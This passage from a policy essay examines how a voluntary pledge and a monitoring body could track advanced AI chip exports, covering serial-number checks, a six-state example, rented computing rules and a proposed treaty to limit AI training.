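| Reported in warehouses at the end | 1,800 |
| Unaccounted for | 1,200 |

With serial numbers, the body can tell which 1,200 chips are missing and search for them in other countries' reports. If it finds 700 at a repair depot or on a flight that landed after the quarter ended, 500 are still missing, or 1.7 per cent of arrivals.

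But a government or company can make the records balance by reporting chips as installed when they aren't, roughly as a false end user does.

The body draws serial numbers at random from the whole register and asks the owners to show those chips by video, return or visit. It has no legal powers, so it has to accept refusals, and these quickly become the main source of doubt. If it draws 150 chips, owners refuse to show 20, and 2 of the other 130 are missing, then the share missing from the sample is between 1.3 per cent (if all 20 are in place) and 14.7 per cent (if none is). For 17,000 installed chips, that means about 230 to 2,500 missing, before allowing for sampling error. Publishing the refusals by owner would at least give sellers a reason to question those owners before the next order.

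The monitoring body should publish on a fixed date. For a quarter ending on 31 March, reports could be due by 30 April. The body could then immediately send private questions to governments, which could have until the end of June to reply. It would publish on 15 July even if someone objected to the contents. Each published report should state how many chips the makers shipped in the quarter and how many of those the submitted reports covered. This schedule is slow, since the public might not hear about a diversion in early January for more than six months.

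The monitoring body could handle disputes without ruling on who was right. It could label each gap as explained, unexplained or confirmed, and reserve "confirmed" for cases with a second, independent source, such as a photograph of a chip's serial number taken in the wrong country. A government that disagrees could attach a signed reply, and the body would keep a public list of its own corrections. Signatories could agree beforehand that only confirmed findings release anyone from a promise.

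The quarterly balance would probably have missed the Gigabyte rack that went to Malaysia as a sample and turned up in Shanghai, because the customer could have reported it as installed. A random check would have found it only by luck. But once somebody in Shanghai had read a serial number, the body could have matched it to the Malaysian entry the same day, without waiting for the manufacturer to search its records and decide what to disclose.

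### Six states whose promises depend on each other

Suppose six fictional states are considering such a pledge. Alder, Birch and Cedar export chips and servers. Elm, Fir and Holly are transit hubs, and Elm and Fir compete for the same freight.

| State | Role | Joins if |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Designs the chips | No condition |
| Birch | Makes the chips | Alder joins, and hubs handling at least 70 per cent of transit trade join |
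| Cedar | Assembles servers | Birch joins |
| Elm | Hub, 50 per cent of transit trade | Fir joins |
| Fir | Hub, 30 per cent | Elm joins |
| Holly | Hub, 20 per cent | Elm or Fir joins |

If all six join, every condition is met, so the procedure used for the Chaco embargo leaves all six in. That procedure removes states whose conditions fail, and repeats until no more drop out. Elm and Fir still have to start on the same day.

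If Holly refuses, the remaining hubs still handle 80 per cent of transit trade, which is enough for Birch, and all five stay. If Elm refuses instead, Fir drops out because it would lose freight to Elm, and Birch drops out because the remaining hubs handle only half the trade. Cedar then follows Birch, and Holly leaves because neither of the larger hubs is in the pledge, so only Alder remains.

Elm can therefore wreck the pledge by declining to sign, as Japan nearly did in 1934. But Birch mainly wants to know where its chips go, and Fir mainly wants to avoid losing business, and neither needs Elm's signature for that. The three exporters could require their own sellers to report every consignment that passes through Elm until somebody installs it. Suppose this covers 40 of Elm's 50 percentage points. If Birch asks for reports on 70 per cent of transit trade, whoever files them, and Fir asks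 only that goods going through Elm need the same paperwork, both stay. Coverage is then 90 per cent, and the other five states remain in the pledge without Elm.

The repaired wording keeps Elm from gaining an advantage only if all three exporters cooperate. If Cedar refuses, its servers can go through Elm without the paperwork, so Fir leaves. Coverage then falls to 60 per cent at most, Birch leaves too, and the group again shrinks to Alder. Under the original wording, Cedar could have refused without affecting anyone.

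Southeast Asia has some of the same features. Singapore signed the declaration and Malaysia didn't, so a Singaporean freight company might reasonably fear losing business to Malaysia because of the extra paperwork. The American licence requirement covers both countries, which removes much of that fear. Malaysia may also supply some data without signing the declaration. In November its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

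### Pledge or binding controls

Critics of pledges can cite Taiwan, where prosecutors currently have no export offence to charge, even if a monitoring body sent them evidence identifying a Taiwanese smuggler. By contrast, the United States put a new rule into force four days after announcing it.

Most governments can't move that fast. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American allies can generally require licences for advanced chips on their own. But they have no real equivalent of the American rule that covers foreign-made goods produced with American technology, and their blacklists are narrower. The EU has no export blacklist, so it has to use sanctions law to target a particular company. Adding an item to Wassenaar's lists can take up to three years even when things go well. CSIS also concludes that controls are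 weak partly because allies differ in their capacity and willingness to use the powers they have.

Binding rules can also go unenforced. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. That May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it until November 2026. *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, in The Korea Times, reports that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. A body that published quarterly counts would have shown this trade growing while the law stayed the same.

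A pledge seems better suited to counting chip shipments than to stopping them. Signatories could leave the bans to national law and promise each other only to report shipments, which is easier to do and to check. This would disappoint anyone who wants the pledge itself to keep chips out of China.

### Whether China has to take part

A pledge to keep chips from China doesn't need China's consent, just as the signatories of the Chaco embargo didn't need Bolivia's. China would have little reason to join such a pledge. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reported.

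Leaving China out has practical costs, though. Chinese customs data showed the unexplained servers from Malaysia, and Beijing could stop publishing figures that detailed.

Whether China should take part depends on the pledge's purpose. A pledge meant to keep China behind has to target China, so observers must work from outside the country. A pledge meant to assure rivals that nobody is secretly building up computing power has to count China's chips to reassure anyone. Belgrade accepted observers on its Bosnian border in 1994, when it stood to gain sanctions relief. Beijing might similarly accept a reporting scheme in return for a benefit, such as steadier access to the chips that Washington already licenses. It would also want to see the American figures.

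Some countries would rather not choose between Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counts 37 members in the Chinese-led organization, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Three of the five countries in the American rule are members of the Chinese-led organization, and might find it easier to report to a neutral office than to one attached to Pax Silica.

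### Sovereignty and commercial secrets

*Issuing 'digital passport' in Panama*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times, called Pax Pass a "hegemonic tool" that extends American technology policy into shipping lanes used by about 170 countries. Pax Pass forbids nothing, so avoiding prohibitions evidently doesn't prevent this objection. The objection has some merit, since whoever issues the credentials decides whose cargo moves quickly. A monitoring body that only compared reports would have less influence over trade, and it would be easier to defend if it were based outside the United States and gave every signatory the same data.

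Companies also worry that quarterly reports would show the body who was buying how many chips, which would be valuable information to rivals. Makers could encode each serial number with a secret key that the body doesn't hold, and decode only the numbers drawn for random checks. The body could still see when two reports listed the same chip. If one firm buys nine-tenths of a country's chips, even a published national total would roughly reveal its purchases, so the body might have to publish that total a year late.

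### Chinese chips and rented computing

A pledge about shipments would not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. The more of these chips there are, the less reason signatories would have to keep the pledge. They could at least define the goods by performance, not by the maker's nationality, so that a Chinese chip passing through Singapore would go into the same register as an American one. Otherwise, buyers in Malaysia or Brazil would see the pledge as a way of tracking only one side's products.

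Renting is the larger gap. Chinese demand for rented chips helped make Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November rule is meant to close this gap. Anyone who knows that covered chips are going to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre, wherever it is, gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance (about 750 H100s). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The limit can also apply when a data centre changes its customers after delivery, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

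The Bureau counts linked data centres together towards the limit, but ten unconnected ones could each rent out 700 H100s without reaching it. A separate provision covers sites where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users.

Its legal footing is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would have given it this authority. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals. If the Bureau is right, some of the trade that Epoch AI treated as lawful and left out of its smuggling estimate may have been illegal.

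The signatories of a pledge could ask data centres to add one line to their quarterly reports giving the share of computing power rented to customers from each country, based on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. Customers could use shell companies to falsify this as easily as buyers use them to falsify a purchase. If signatories refuse to collect the figures, the monitoring body should state in each report that it counts chips and not their users.

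### A treaty that starts at the factory

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter, binding agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think that might take decades. They also think the present course could plausibly end in human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify stopping.

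The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit in training. To enforce these rules, the coalition would track new chips from production, find existing ones with the help of intelligence agencies and police, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A single server with eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 20 H100s, would exceed that limit. States that stayed out would face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, efforts to disrupt their AI projects.

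A limit as low as 16 chips is reasonable given how fast they compute. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the banned 10^24 calculations, while the 1,200 chips that went missing in the example above would need 19 days. A body that did not report January's missing chips until July would do so long after the training run could have finished.

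The draft treaty starts monitoring at the factory. According to notes on a version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, monitoring production is feasible because so few companies are involved. The bottlenecks are TSMC, the two or three companies that dominate the special memory AI chips need, and ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the necessary lithography machines. Inspectors could begin with memory, processors, packaging, testing and server assembly. AI chips have large amounts of fast memory, which makes them easy to tell from phone chips made in the same plants.

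Under the notes, parties could sell chips to each other with a presumption of approval, but not to outsiders, which gives countries a reason to join. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because a country could join, build up an industry and then withdraw. If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban AI chip production.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They propose building up to the full agreement in stages, and a voluntary pledge could test parts of it. If TSMC and the memory makers reported their output each quarter, the monitoring body could learn how closely factory totals match the chips that exporters and transit states report. It could also learn how many chip owners refuse random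 checks, how long it takes to explain a discrepancy that has an innocent cause, and whether an international office can keep a company's order book secret. Signatories could test a mild form of the agreement's main incentive by giving faster licences to countries whose reports balance.

If 2 per cent of chips were still unaccounted for after a year of cooperation among friendly governments, the treaty's limit would be unworkable without much stronger inspections. A good result would prove less, because Pax Silica's members are mostly American partners, whereas the treaty depends on the United States and China opening their factories and data centres to each other. A pledge without China could not test that, or whether the parties would punish a powerful member that cheated.
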